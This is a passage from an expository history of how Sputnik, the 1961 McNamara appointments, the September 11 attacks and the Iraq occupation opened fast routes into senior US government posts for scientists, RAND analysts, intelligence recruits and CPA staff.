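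These recruits planned ARPA's first projects, estimated the budgets and had the most say in choosing contractors. They had skipped the career ladder even more completely than the famous scientists in the White House. But they needed government officials to sign the decisions, and critics objected to the arrangement almost at once. At the end of 1958 Johnson began hiring government staff to take over work he thought career officials should do.

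NASA depended much more on an existing organisation. It opened on 1 October 1958 and absorbed NACA, the flight research agency that Bush had once chaired, with its laboratories and about 8,000 employees. Congress gave NASA statutory authority over civilian space activities and let it appoint up to 260 specialists outside the ordinary pay rules. NASA could also start especially well-qualified scientists who were new to government up to two grades higher than usual.

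Eisenhower appointed Keith Glennan, the 52-year-old president of the Case Institute of Technology, to run NASA. Glennan had already served on the Atomic Energy Commission. His deputy, Hugh Dryden, was 60 and had spent his career in government research, most recently as head of NACA. NASA and the armed services then took over most of ARPA's space projects, and by the 1961 budget year ARPA had only a little over $200 million to spend.

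### Herbert York's fourteen months

York rose faster than any other scientist in this group, but he had already been running a nuclear weapons laboratory for five years when Sputnik launched.

York owed much of his early progress to Lawrence. After the war he returned to Berkeley as a graduate student and used the large cyclotron, a particle accelerator, at night, when the professors did not want it. Lawrence liked to walk round his laboratories at odd hours and came by about once a week to ask York what he was doing. In *Interview with Herbert F. York* (Palevsky, 2007), York called their relationship "almost a father-son relation". After the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, Lawrence sent him to help measure American nuclear explosions, and then had him set up the Livermore laboratory in 1952. Its staff grew from fewer than 700 in 1953 to more than 3,000 in 1958.

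York also joined the Air Force's science advisory board in 1953 and the Army's advisory panel in 1956, according to the American Institute of Physics. All of this came before Sputnik, and his biggest early chance came from an earlier alarm over Soviet nuclear weapons.

Sputnik brought York to Washington, where he joined PSAC in late 1957, around his 36th birthday. The following March he became ARPA's chief scientist. McElroy had earlier considered the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who wanted to bring 10 to 15 colleagues with him. Killian favoured York, though the two had not known each other long. York later said Killian thought he "knew what was necessary, could contribute effectively, and was available". York took the job through IDA, so he was a contractor's employee while serving as ARPA's chief scientist.

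In 1958 Congress also created the post of Director of Defense Research and Engineering to supervise research across the Defense Department. The job was open from August until December, when Eisenhower gave it to York, then 37, according to Time. It was the third-ranking position in the defense secretary's office, according to Physics Today's *Herbert Frank York*. York reported directly to the secretary, and ARPA's chief scientist soon reported to York.

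In about fourteen months, he had gone from running one laboratory to overseeing all of the Pentagon's research. The crisis was a shortcut because the last two jobs had not existed when Sputnik went up, and no one was in line for them. Without it, his record and friends might well have gotten him a similar post in his forties, but he would probably have had to wait for someone to leave. He stayed until 1961, when he became the first chancellor of the University of California, San Diego. Harold Brown, who had worked under him at Livermore, succeeded him at the Pentagon.

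### JASON and the next generation

York and other senior physicists worried that the government still depended on people who had made their names during the war. In the summer of 1958 the Princeton physicist John Wheeler and others ran Project 137, a study meant to interest more scientists in defence problems. York and Wheeler also wrote to young researchers such as Murray Gell-Mann, who was not yet 30, to recruit them for longer-term work.

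A few theoretical physicists were meanwhile planning to start a company. They earned good money consulting for defence contractors in the summers, but the contractors made twice as much from their work. Charles Townes, a Columbia physicist then at IDA, persuaded them to set up a group there instead, and York approved $250,000 for it. Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* dates the founding of the group, named JASON, to December 1959. The group held its first summer study in 1960.

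The founders invited people they knew and admired, and about 80% accepted. Members kept their university posts and worked for JASON about a day a week during the academic year and several weeks in the summer, for roughly $200 a day. Each spring they went to Washington for secret briefings on military problems and then chose which of the problems to study. Townes also recruited older advisers, most of them well-known conservatives, including Teller. These advisers gave JASON some protection if opponents attacked its younger members' politics.

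JASON's early members included people who had been too young for wartime research. Gell-Mann was 15 when the war ended, and Sidney Drell was 19 or younger. Other members had taken part in it. Norman Kroll told Aaserud (1986), in *Interview of Norman Kroll*, that he had worked on magnetrons, the tubes that powered radar sets, at Columbia's Radiation Laboratory. Val Fitch had been at Los Alamos. The members all belonged to a small circle of excellent physicists, and a newcomer without friends in it had little chance of an invitation.

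JASON membership gave them access to secret information and to senior officials, but no authority over money or policy. It could also lead to a seat on PSAC, the White House's science advisory committee. Marvin Goldberger, JASON's first chairman, joined PSAC in 1965, Drell in 1966, Gell-Mann in 1969, when he was about 40, and Fitch in 1970. They were younger than most of the committee's first members had been, but they had already advised the government for several years.

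### Who saved years?

Killian and Rabi gained the least time, since both were in their fifties and Eisenhower already knew and consulted them. Killian's new title gave him a regular place in meetings he had attended only occasionally, but he had already spent about fifteen years managing research. Wiesner gained more, joining PSAC at 42 and becoming Kennedy's science adviser at 45, a post Eisenhower had created because of Sputnik. Johnson may have skipped the most career steps, since he went straight from making electronics to directing the country's military space projects. He owed the job to McElroy rather than to any expertise in space, and he left after less than two years.

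For most young scientists, Sputnik meant money for education and research. Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in 1958 to support students, especially in science and mathematics. Physics enrolments grew faster than those in any other field, as Bridger notes, and the number of physics doctorates doubled between 1960 and 1968. Someone who started a doctorate in 1958 with federal support could expect to finish in the early 1960s and find plenty of junior jobs in universities, companies and government laboratories.

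## How did RAND analysts reach senior Pentagon posts under McNamara?

In 1961 a small group of economists, several of them in their thirties or younger, gained a large say in which weapons the United States bought. They came in with President Kennedy through an ordinary change of administration, not an emergency, but the mood was anxious. Kennedy had campaigned on the charge that Eisenhower had let a "missile gap" open in the Soviet Union's favour, though the gap turned out not to exist. Bacevich's *Field Marshal McNamara* quotes Kennedy warning the country after ten days in office that "Each day the crises multiply."

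### What RAND had worked out

Most of the group came from the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. Charles Hitch had founded its Economics Division and led it for thirteen years, according to INFORMS's *Charles Hitch*. The Air Force gave RAND's analysts a good deal of freedom, and in return they kept their advice confidential and did not talk to the press, the Army or the Navy. Alain Enthoven, who worked there, recalled in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right* that a RAND study in the late 1950s advised the Air Force not to oppose the Navy's new Polaris missile submarine, because it was a good weapon.

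Their method was systems analysis, which compares the cost and effect of different ways of reaching a military aim. The analyst states the aim in measurable terms, such as the number of targets a force could destroy after a Soviet attack, and then looks for the alternative that achieves the most for a given sum or reaches the aim for the least money. RAND's economists counted airfields, crews and years of maintenance as part of a bomber's cost, and discounted future spending to a present value so that they could compare the bomber with a missile. Wartime operational researchers had mostly looked for better ways to use existing equipment, whereas systems analysts asked what to buy next.

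In 1960 Hitch and his colleague Roland McKean published *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, which explained the method and how to build a defence budget around it. Enthoven and another RAND analyst, Henry Rowen, wrote about the same problems for professional economists in *Defense Planning and Organization* (1961). The group had therefore written down its proposals before it had any power to carry them out.

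### The appointments of 1961

Robert McNamara was 44 and had been president of the Ford Motor Company for only a few weeks when Kennedy chose him as defence secretary. He had calculated supply needs for the Army Air Forces during the war, then risen at Ford by expanding its financial staff. Kennedy let him choose his own team, according to *Civilian Control*, a scholarly account of McNamara's Pentagon.

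McNamara made Hitch his comptroller, the official in charge of the budget. Hitch's book had made him the best-known economist of defence, which presumably helped, but McNamara may have noticed him for another reason. Time's *Brains Behind the Muscle*, written that year, attributed it to praise from high officials, and reported that McNamara told Hitch, "Your dossier is the fullest." Hitch was about 50 and had run a large research division, so he was already eminent, though an outsider.

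Enthoven was much younger but already worked at the Pentagon. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), he explained that he had grown frustrated at RAND because his studies seemed to end up in the files. Hitch, then his boss, suggested that he take a year's leave to see the Pentagon for himself. In May 1960, at 29, Enthoven joined Herbert York's research and engineering office. Almost as soon as McNamara chose Hitch, Hitch phoned Enthoven, who at 30 took charge of systems analysis in the comptroller's office. Rowen, at 35, became a deputy assistant secretary for policy planning. He supplied much of the strategy McNamara announced in 1962, under which the United States would answer a surprise attack by striking Soviet military targets and sparing cities.

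Harold Brown rose through the physicists' network rather than through RAND. A nuclear physicist who had earned his doctorate from Columbia at 21, he followed York as director of the Livermore laboratory and then, at 33, took over York's Pentagon post. Time's *The Pentagon's Whiz Kids*, from 1962, noted that he had "direct power", unlike most of the others. Brown's office soon competed with the systems analysts, according to Kent's *Thinking About America’s Defense*.

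### How a paper became a budget

In the 1950s the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended forces to the secretary of defense, and budget officials recommended sums of money, but neither group matched forces to their costs. The services planned by mission and weapon, while the budget covered a single year and was divided into categories such as personnel and construction. No one could easily tell the secretary how much the country was spending on, for example, nuclear retaliation.

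Hitch left the old budget headings in place and added a step between the plans and the budget, creating the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System. In the planning stage, officials estimated what forces the country needed. In programming, they grouped everything by mission, so that Air Force bombers and Navy submarines appeared together under strategic retaliation, and projected forces and costs several years ahead. In budgeting, they turned the next year of that programme into a request to Congress.

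The grouping made it much harder to argue as the Navy did in 1961, when it gave McNamara a calculation of how many Polaris submarines the country needed. The Navy had worked back from the list of Soviet targets without mentioning the Air Force, which then controlled most of the nuclear weapons.

The analysts' influence came mainly from the draft presidential memorandum. Each spring the Joint Chiefs proposed a strategy and force levels, McNamara replied with provisional guidance, and the services asked for changes. Civilian analysts then compared the alternatives and drafted a memorandum recommending which forces to buy. The chiefs and the services commented on it in the autumn, McNamara revised it, and it went to the president. The analysts chose the draft's alternatives and assumptions, and the services had to argue against a text they had not written. Once McNamara accepted the memorandum,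 it shaped the budget.

The chiefs lost an early chance to write the first version. According to the OSD Historical Office, the official historians of the defence secretary's office, the chiefs sent McNamara a plan for nuclear forces in August 1961 in which they disagreed about the number of every major weapon. He asked them to try again, but their second plan contained the same disagreements. In late September he circulated a memorandum by Hitch's analysts instead. There were three such memorandums that year and sixteen by 1968.

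In 1963, Enthoven had a staff of only 26. That year, Time's *The Whizziest Kid* credited his recommendations with ending the Skybolt missile, for a net saving of $2 billion, and with saving an estimated $10 billion on the B-70 bomber. He could not cancel weapons programmes himself, and he met Kennedy only once, to receive a medal. But he advised the defence secretary directly, so his role was already senior before he became a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary at 34.

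### How many warheads were enough?

The 1961 memorandum relied on marginal reasoning, which means judging spending by what the next billion dollars would add rather than by what the whole force could do. The services' plans would have cost $10 billion more than the analysts' plan and destroyed few additional targets. The analysts also compared weapons at equal cost. For the price of 45 more B-52 bombers, the Pentagon could buy 250 Minuteman missiles in protected silos, or six Polaris submarines carrying a total of 96 missiles.

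Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later published a table in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that applies the same reasoning to the destruction of the Soviet Union. According to the summary in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, 100 one-megaton warheads that reached their targets after a Soviet first strike would kill about 37 million people, or 15% of the Soviet population, and destroy 59% of Soviet industry. Two hundred would kill 21% of the population and destroy 72% of industry.

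The second hundred warheads therefore add 6 percentage points to the deaths, or roughly 15 million people, and 13 points to the industrial damage. They cost at least as much as the first hundred but kill 40% as many people and destroy less than a quarter as much industry, because the first warheads would already have hit the biggest cities and factories. Enthoven called this the flat part of the curve, where spending more adds hardly any destruction.

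McNamara judged a nuclear force adequate if it could destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. One hundred warheads would destroy enough industry but not enough of the population, while two hundred would meet both thresholds. The analysts doubted that the additional deaths from a larger force would deter a Soviet leader who was not deterred by two hundred warheads.

The table counts only warheads that reach their targets. The United States had to buy many more, because some would be lost in the Soviet attack, fail in flight or be stopped by defences. McNamara eventually stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. Together with the bombers, these left a very large margin.

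The table also cannot show where on the curve to stop. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the 20 to 25% figure was McNamara's judgment, which the president and Congress had accepted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* calls the assumptions behind the figure arbitrary, and quotes William Kaufmann, another RAND analyst, recalling that McNamara kept asking him for a "ceiling". The figure was probably most useful as a reason to refuse the Air Force's requests for more. The arithmetic was sound, but a secretary who wanted a bigger force could have justified one with the same table by picking a higher percentage.

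### The officers' objections

Many officers resented being overruled by people who had never held a military command. General Thomas White, a retired Air Force chief of staff, said he was "profoundly apprehensive" of these "defense intellectuals", who he thought lacked the worldliness to stand up to the Soviet Union. His successor, Curtis LeMay, worried that the budgeting system would replace "mature military judgment".

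The political scientist Robert Art, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The false efficiency of systems analysis* (2021), explained why the officers felt so displaced. McNamara insisted on cost-effectiveness studies, which only he and his small staff knew how to do well. This turned career experts into novices and inexperienced appointees into professionals. McNamara had changed which qualifications counted, so the analysts did not need thirty years of military experience.

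Enthoven replied that experience could mislead. A man who had spent his life developing bombers would tend to want more bombers, even after missiles had made them a poor investment. He also thought that rank and discipline made it hard for officers to question their own service's plans. His argument has considerable merit, but the civilians also had reason to please their boss. By 1967 many military leaders believed the memorandums were being used to justify forces McNamara's office had already chosen.

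The other main objection was that numbers leave out what matters most in war. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led the development of nuclear submarines, told Congress in 1968 that the studies read like "a game of classroom logic". Enthoven answered that analysis should be "the servant of judgment". When his staff did not know a quantity, they calculated the result with a low, a high and a most likely value. If all three results supported the same decision, the uncertainty mattered little; otherwise, the secretary knew where he had to use his judgment or hedge against the uncertainty.

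His best example was the Army's proposed defence of American cities against missiles. McNamara told Enthoven and the secretary of the Army to go through their calculations together and either agree or write down why they differed. Most of the disputes made little difference to the result. It depended on whether the Soviet Union would respond with multiple warheads and decoys, which it could afford and which would make the defence ineffective. The Army had assumed in its studies, without saying so, that it would not. Enthoven did not think anyone could calculate the probability of a Soviet response, but the analysis showed McNamara that this was the judgment he had to make.

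This reply is convincing when people can see the assumptions and argue about them, but less so when everyone learns to produce the numbers they need. The services adopted the method and often arranged their data to support what they already wanted. One Air Force general joked, "Our program is cost-effective no matter what the cost." The analysts also made mistakes. Enthoven told a Senate committee that large errors in estimating the cost of new weapons had become much less likely, but within a year many weapons were costing far more than his office had projected.

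### The argument over Vietnam

The analysts played only a small part in running the Vietnam War, but critics often blamed the war on McNamara's faith in numbers, and the analysts shared the blame. Enthoven's office planned forces for future years, while McNamara reviewed the bombing targets and President Johnson approved them. The Pentagon's Vietnam policy came largely from a separate office, International Security Affairs. Enthoven later complained that General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, did not want a rigorous study of which operations worked. When Enthoven argued from statistics that heavier bombing of North Vietnam would be ineffective, his opponents answered that the bombing had failed because of civilian restrictions.

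Enthoven and McNamara calculated, over the Joint Chiefs' objections, that the existing forces could simultaneously fight in Southeast Asia, reinforce Europe and handle a small crisis elsewhere. This was one of the main conclusions of Enthoven's office. In January 1968 North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, and a week later the communists attacked across South Vietnam. The United States sent 302 aircraft to South Korea, and McNamara had to tell Johnson that the 332 replacing them at home were "cats and dogs". The forces available could do little more than fight in Vietnam. That May a congressman called Enthoven "the most dangerous man we have in Government today". In December Enthoven told the LBJ Presidential Library that the Pentagon's disappointments had usually come from too little analysis, which is hard to accept in this case.

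### The alarm or the patron?

Fear of the Soviet Union helped the analysts in some ways. It made Congress willing to spend more on defence, and after Sputnik Congress passed the 1958 law that gave McNamara much of his authority over the services. But the same fear existed in the late 1950s, when RAND's studies were being filed away without action. It also created pressure to buy more weapons, while the analysts spent much of their time arguing for fewer.

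The larger change in 1961 was the arrival of McNamara, who wanted to use the analysts' method. John Rubel, Brown's deputy, was struck by "the enormous difference one man can make" without any change in the law. Enthoven thought that if the services had believed the new system was only his and Hitch's idea, they would have gone straight to McNamara to get around it. He also credited at least ten years of earlier research at RAND. McNamara's support would have helped the analysts much less if they had still needed to invent their method.

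Johnson soon tried the system without those advantages. On 25 August 1965 he told his cabinet to introduce it across the government (*Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, 1965). Each agency was to define its objectives, compare ways of reaching them and plan its spending several years ahead. Most agencies first used the system in May 1966, when they sent rough spending plans to the Budget Bureau, according to Held's *PPBS comes to Washington* (1966). Johnson then had his budget director review how well the system was working in each agency and report every quarter from early 1967.

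Brookings' *Financing the fight* (2021) recounts that the experiment failed but the Pentagon kept the system. Enthoven had supported the extension but doubted that a president could impose it by order. He thought each agency needed a head who wanted it, capable analysts and years of research into its own problems. His doubts fit the view that McNamara's backing and RAND's earlier research mattered more to the analysts' rise than the sense of crisis did. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the aims of a housing or education programme are often harder to measure than the number of targets a missile force can destroy.

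## Who rose after September 11?

The American government expanded far more after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 than it had after Sputnik. Congress approved an extra $40 billion within nine days. *Top Secret America* (Priest and Arkin, 2010) counts at least 263 organisations that the government created or reorganised in response over the next eight years. The Defense Intelligence Agency grew from 7,500 employees to 16,500 in the same period. Tens of thousands of people joined the government for the first time, but the senior posts went almost entirely to well-established politicians, lawyers, military officers and officials.

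### Sixty thousand screeners

Before the attacks, private contractors screened passengers at American airports, and their staff turnover averaged 105% a year. On 19 November 2001 President Bush signed a law that gave the Transportation Department one year to replace them with federal employees. The law freed the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) from the usual hiring rules. Officials first estimated that they would need 30,000 screeners, then doubled that estimate.

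The TSA paid NCS Pearson, which had little experience of federal hiring, to find passenger screeners. About 1.7 million people applied, 129,000 passed the tests and 61,292 took jobs, according to Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003). The TSA had screeners at all 429 major airports by the deadline. But NCS Pearson's contract, originally estimated at $103 million, cost $700 million, and the department's inspector general found that it contained no safeguards against cost increases.

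Screening was a junior job, and for most recruits it did not lead to authority over policy or money. The small group that designed the TSA had better opportunities. The transportation secretary, Norman Mineta, borrowed several company executives for this group, including Kip Hawley of the logistics firm Arzoon, who became head of the TSA in 2005. That year Mineta's former deputy, Michael Jackson, became deputy secretary of homeland security. Helping to found the agency clearly helped both men, but neither was a newcomer. Hawley had worked in the Reagan administration, and Jackson was already the second-ranking official in a cabinet department.

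### The first leaders

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 merged 22 agencies, with about 180,000 employees, into the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). It created 23 senior posts that needed Senate confirmation, from the secretary down to a dozen assistant secretaries. Two years later Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. It also placed the National Counterterrorism Center permanently under the new director, to combine the agencies' information about terrorism.

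The table lists the first holders of the main posts and the second homeland security secretary. The Department of Homeland Security's *Senior Leadership* is the source for the department's names and dates.

| Official | New post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Ridge | Secretary of homeland security, 2003 | Governor of Pennsylvania, former congressman |
| Gordon England | Deputy secretary, 2003 | Secretary of the Navy, former defence executive |
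| Asa Hutchinson | Under secretary for borders and transport, 2003 | Head of the Drug Enforcement Administration, former congressman and prosecutor |
| Michael Brown | Under secretary for emergencies, 2003 | Lawyer, senior official at the disaster agency FEMA |
| Frank Libutti | Under secretary for intelligence and infrastructure, 2003 | Retired Marine Corps general |
| Charles McQueary | Under secretary for science, 2003 | Engineer and defence executive |
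| Janet Hale | Under secretary for management, 2003 | Senior federal budget official |
| Michael Chertoff | Secretary of homeland security, 2005 | Federal judge, former head of the Justice Department's criminal division |
| John Negroponte | Director of National Intelligence, 2005 | Career diplomat, ambassador to Iraq |
| Michael Hayden | Principal deputy director of national intelligence, 2005 | Air Force general, head of the National Security Agency |
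| Thomas Fingar | Deputy director of national intelligence for analysis, 2005 | Head of the State Department's intelligence bureau |

McQueary was the only one who came straight from a company. Brown was the youngest, at 48. The new leaders had to persuade old and proud organisations such as the Coast Guard and the Secret Service to work together, and to defend the results before Congress. This required seniority and political skill more than rare technical knowledge, so these posts were much less open to young specialists than the wartime radar laboratory had been.

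Brown came closest to being a political loyalist. He had spent most of the 1990s at a horse breeders' association, and he joined FEMA in 2001 through his friend Joe Allbaugh, who had managed Bush's election campaign. The Senate later confirmed Brown as FEMA's deputy director. The reorganisation then made him an under secretary in the new department without another Senate vote, which the Homeland Security Act allowed for officials whose duties stayed similar. He resigned in September 2005 amid criticism of the government's response to Hurricane Katrina.

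A few younger people reached senior posts later. In January 2006 Bush used a recess appointment to put Julie Myers, 36, in charge of immigration enforcement, after senators from both parties had questioned her experience. She was a former prosecutor and had been Chertoff's chief of staff at the Justice Department. Like Enthoven in 1961, she already knew the head of her department, but she had no new method to offer, while he did.

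### The analysts hired after 2001

The intelligence agencies had the strongest reason to promote newcomers quickly. In the 1990s they had cut or left unfilled some 23,000 positions, so by 2001 they had few people in mid-career. They then hired as fast as they could. Hayden, by then the CIA's director, said in 2007 that more than half of his staff had joined since the attacks, and a fifth of his analysts within the past year, according to Government Executive's *CIA's Biggest Challenge* (2007). Across all the agencies, more than 35% of employees had five years' experience or less. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *The US Intelligence Community's Five Year Strategic Human Capital Plan* (2006) described the shortage of mid-career staff as "a deep and disturbing valley" between two "humps" of newer and more experienced employees.

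This gap might have moved new recruits into middle management, but most had to wait. Ronald Sanders, the first personnel chief for all the intelligence agencies, said in Government Executive's *The Spy Gap* (2007) that most were in entry-level jobs. A former CIA assistant director estimated that an analyst needed three to five years of experience and a spy about seven. RAND later put the average time for an analyst to reach a high standard at ten years.

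Tom Waters, a business consultant, was 36 when he applied to the CIA three days after the September 11 attacks. The agency took nearly a year to offer him a job, and he joined its first class of trainee spies recruited after the attacks, alongside investment bankers and corporate lawyers. But the CIA based promotion and pay on time served and gave him no credit for his business career. He concluded that he could not support a family on a starting salary, left in February 2005, and became a defence contractor.

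The FBI started its new intelligence analysts at higher grades. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Hire, Train, and Retain Intelligence Analysts* (2005) surveyed the bureau's analysts and found that those hired in the previous three years had entered at GS-10 on average, compared with GS-5 for their predecessors. Much of this difference came from the FBI recruiting different people. Many of the earlier analysts had joined in lower-level jobs, often without a degree, whereas 56% of the new ones had advanced degrees, which earn a higher starting grade anywhere in government. But some outsiders did enter at high grades, with 18% of the newcomers starting at GS-13 or GS-14. Many of the new analysts had military or intelligence experience, which probably helped.

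The auditors thought the new analysts were very well qualified, but the FBI struggled to keep enough of them. Between October 2001 and July 2004, it gained 540 analysts, including transfers from other FBI jobs, and lost 291. In September 2004, 32% of its analyst positions were still vacant.

The intelligence reforms added a sensible but extra step for an ambitious recruit of 2002. Investigators had found that the agencies did not share what they knew, so the new director's office decided to require service in more than one agency before promotion to a senior position. A decade after the attacks, inexperience remained a problem. The American Interest's *A Few Knowledgeable Men* (2012) said that more than half of all analysts had under five years' experience, and that analysts as a group were probably the least experienced since 1947.

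### The advantage of an existing clearance

Since the recruits were not ready for mid-level work, the agencies filled much of the gap with contractors. The number of contractors at the CIA nearly doubled in five years and passed its permanent staff of about 17,500, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Agencies Outsourcing to Fill Key Jobs*. Contractors often supplied people who had already worked for the intelligence agencies, whereas ARPA had used a contractor after Sputnik to bring in engineers from industry.

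Retired officers who still held a security clearance could start almost at once, while a new clearance could take more than a year. In *Neglect the IC's human capital at our peril* (Government Executive, 2025), Sanders wrote that the country could not have recovered from the attacks without these "formers". Contractors also hired away serving officers whom the government had trained and cleared. The intelligence director's office complained in 2006 that contractors would then "lease" these officers back to the government "at considerably greater expense".

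The vetting worked against some of the outsiders the agencies needed most. The agencies were badly short of Arabic, Dari and Pashto speakers, but investigators were wary of applicants with relatives or business ties abroad, and many native speakers from immigrant families had both. In 2007 Michael McConnell, the second director of national intelligence, was still trying to ease the rules for them.

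### Two commissions

The plan for a homeland security department existed before the attacks. In January 2001 a 14-member commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine FEMA with several other agencies. The commission warned that an attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* calls this one of several early warnings that were ignored. Ten days after the attacks, a Senate committee entered the plan into the record of a hearing on how to organise the government against terrorism. Bush at first preferred a small White House office under Ridge, but in June 2002 he proposed a department larger than the agency Hart and Rudman had wanted.

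Bush chose a political ally who already worked in the White House to run it, rather than Hart or Rudman. McElroy had similarly picked a business acquaintance instead of a scientist to run ARPA.

Lee Hamilton, a former congressman who had served on the Hart-Rudman commission, became vice chairman of the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the president set up in November 2002 to investigate the attacks. Philip Zelikow, a historian who had worked on the first President Bush's National Security Council staff, led its temporary staff of about 80. The commission interviewed more than 1,200 people. Its July 2004 report said that the director of central intelligence had "too many jobs", because he ran the CIA, coordinated the other agencies and advised the president, and recommended a separate national intelligence director.

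Within five months of the 9/11 Commission's report, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of director of national intelligence. Others had proposed such a post before, including a congressional inquiry in 2002, but the commission had an authoritative account of the failure, a bipartisan membership, and victims' families campaigning for its proposals in an election year. Its investigators held only temporary posts, yet they helped bring about a major change in how the government managed intelligence.

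The change was weaker than they had intended. The intelligence director had broad responsibilities but, as RAND observed, uncertain authority, because most of the agencies belonged to other departments. Negroponte began in spring 2005 with 11 people in a vault near the White House. Two senior officials told Priest and Arkin that even before he arrived, the Defense Department had moved billions of dollars into a budget his office could not control.

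Some of the investigators later took senior government posts. Zelikow became counselor of the State Department in 2005 under Condoleezza Rice, with whom he had written a book. Christopher Kojm, his deputy on the commission, became chairman of the National Intelligence Council in 2009. Kojm had previously been a State Department intelligence official and an aide to Hamilton. The commission gave both men prominence, but they already had useful experience and patrons.

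Michael Leiter came closer to being a newcomer. He had been a Navy flight officer, a Supreme Court clerk and a federal prosecutor, but not an intelligence official. In his mid-thirties he worked for another commission, which Bush set up in 2004 to study intelligence on weapons of mass destruction after the errors over Iraq. He then joined Negroponte's new office and was acting director of the National Counterterrorism Center by the end of 2007, at about 38. Like Herbert York after Sputnik, he rose through organisations that had not existed a few years earlier. But his legal credentials were exceptional, and few of the people hired after the attacks could have taken the same path.

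Leiter's centre had a serious failure on Christmas Day 2009, when a Nigerian man, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit before a passenger stopped him. Several agencies had pieces of information about him, which reached the centre among some 5,000 items a day. Dennis Blair, then the intelligence director, told Congress that he had not made clear who was primarily responsible for following such leads. This suggests that organisation was a bigger problem than the quality of recruits, though Leiter asked for more analysts to add to his 300.

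### Turnover at the new department

DHS had trouble keeping its senior staff. England left after eight months. At the TSA, a fifth of executives left in fiscal year 2005, according to Government Executive's *TSA works to reduce attrition among top staff* (2009), though the rate fell to 10% by 2008. GAO found that the department as a whole consistently lost executives at a higher rate than the TSA from 2004 to 2008.

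*Critical Leadership Vacancies Impede U.S. Dept. of Homeland Security* (2007), a report by the Democratic majority's staff on the House Committee on Homeland Security, found that 138 of the department's 575 senior positions, or 24%, were vacant in May 2007. The department, then part of a Republican administration, replied that it had added 73 executive posts two months earlier. Even if all of those had been empty, 65 of the other 502 posts, about 13%, would still have been vacant. By November the department's personnel chief was saying that it had "virtually no vacancies".

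The committee also quoted a magazine report that few career officials had risen even to middle management. In Government Executive's *Transition Threat* (2008), Edward Stephenson of the National Academy of Public Administration disputed that the department was unusually political, but he too was concerned about so many leaders leaving at once. The department expected to lose 80 non-career executives by the time a new president took office in January 2009.

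Their departure let some career officials move up. Gale Rossides had been a training specialist at the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms before she joined the small group that set up the TSA in 2002. She became the agency's acting head when Hawley left in January 2009, and ran it until mid-2010 because President Obama's first two nominees withdrew.

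## What went wrong with staffing the occupation of Iraq?

Most of the people the US government hired after September 11 began in junior jobs. But less than two years later, a few Americans in their twenties were helping to run occupied Iraq's finances within weeks of arriving. They worked for the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), which governed Iraq from May 2003 until 28 June 2004, after the American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein.

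Paul Bremer, the retired ambassador who led the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), had full executive, legislative and judicial authority, according to *Occupying Iraq* (Dobbins et al., 2009), a RAND history based on interviews and CPA documents. His senior advisers ran the Iraqi ministries directly until August 2003 and kept considerable control over spending after Iraqi ministers took office. The CPA spent about $20 billion of Iraqi money, according to *Hard Lessons* (SIGIR, 2009), a report by the special inspector general who audited the reconstruction. But the people in these senior roles depended heavily on others. Bremer had no authority over the 98% of official American personnel in Iraq who were under military command, and looters had stripped most of the public buildings.

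### Recruiting through the Pentagon

Before the war, planners assumed that Iraqi officials would go back to work when the fighting stopped. Instead, the ministries collapsed, and the Coalition Provisional Authority needed many more people than anyone had lined up. It hoped to borrow them from federal departments, but most sent few. In March 2004, only 149 of its 1,196 staff were on loan from civilian agencies.

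In the summer of 2003 the Pentagon set up a recruiting team for the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) in its White House Liaison Office, modelled partly on the teams that staff a new president's administration. It hired people without the usual competition under section 3161, the law on temporary organisations. Agencies had mostly used this power to fill boards and commissions, according to *Iraq Reconstruction* (2006), SIGIR's study of the CPA's personnel problems. More than a fifth of the CPA's staff in March 2004 had joined under section 3161. Some recruits reached Baghdad within 3 to 15 weeks, but others waited up to 10 months.

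Jim O'Beirne, a former Army officer and political appointee, ran the office. The best-known account of his methods is by Rajiv Chandrasekaran, a former Baghdad bureau chief for the Washington Post who interviewed scores of former CPA staff. In The Seattle Times' *GOP loyalty dictated who would rebuild Iraq* (2006), a condensed version of his reporting, he wrote that O'Beirne sought résumés from Republican congressmen, conservative think tanks and party activists. O'Beirne's staff asked applicants whether they had voted for George W. Bush in 2000, and rejected some who spoke Arabic or had rebuilt other countries after wars. The condensed version says that applicants had to be Republican Party members, but the Post's more careful wording, as quoted in The Nation's *Lab Rat for Crony Capitalism*, was that loyalty to the administration "seemed most important".

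The Defense Department had denied in 2004 that ideology played any role in hiring, according to *Rep. Waxman Requests Documents and Briefing on CPA Cronyism Allegations* (2006), a Democratic congressman's request for the hiring records. O'Beirne did not respond to Chandrasekaran, but the conservative magazine National Review defended him, saying that he was eager to find Arabic speakers and that few opponents of the war had sought to serve in a war zone. That is probably true, but many career officials and aid specialists were neither opponents of the war nor known supporters of the president.

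Fred Smith, the deputy head of the CPA's Washington office, told Dobbins and colleagues that there was "a clear political saliva test". National Review noted that Smith had been forced out of his job, which might have made him hostile. But an employee who worked near O'Beirne described much the same thing in an email to a friend. Dobbins and colleagues also concluded that, after former staff had criticised the CPA in the press, the office vetted recruits closely for party affiliation. The evidence that loyalty counted is strong, but nobody seems to have established how many qualified people it kept out.

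### The stock exchange, the budget and the hospitals

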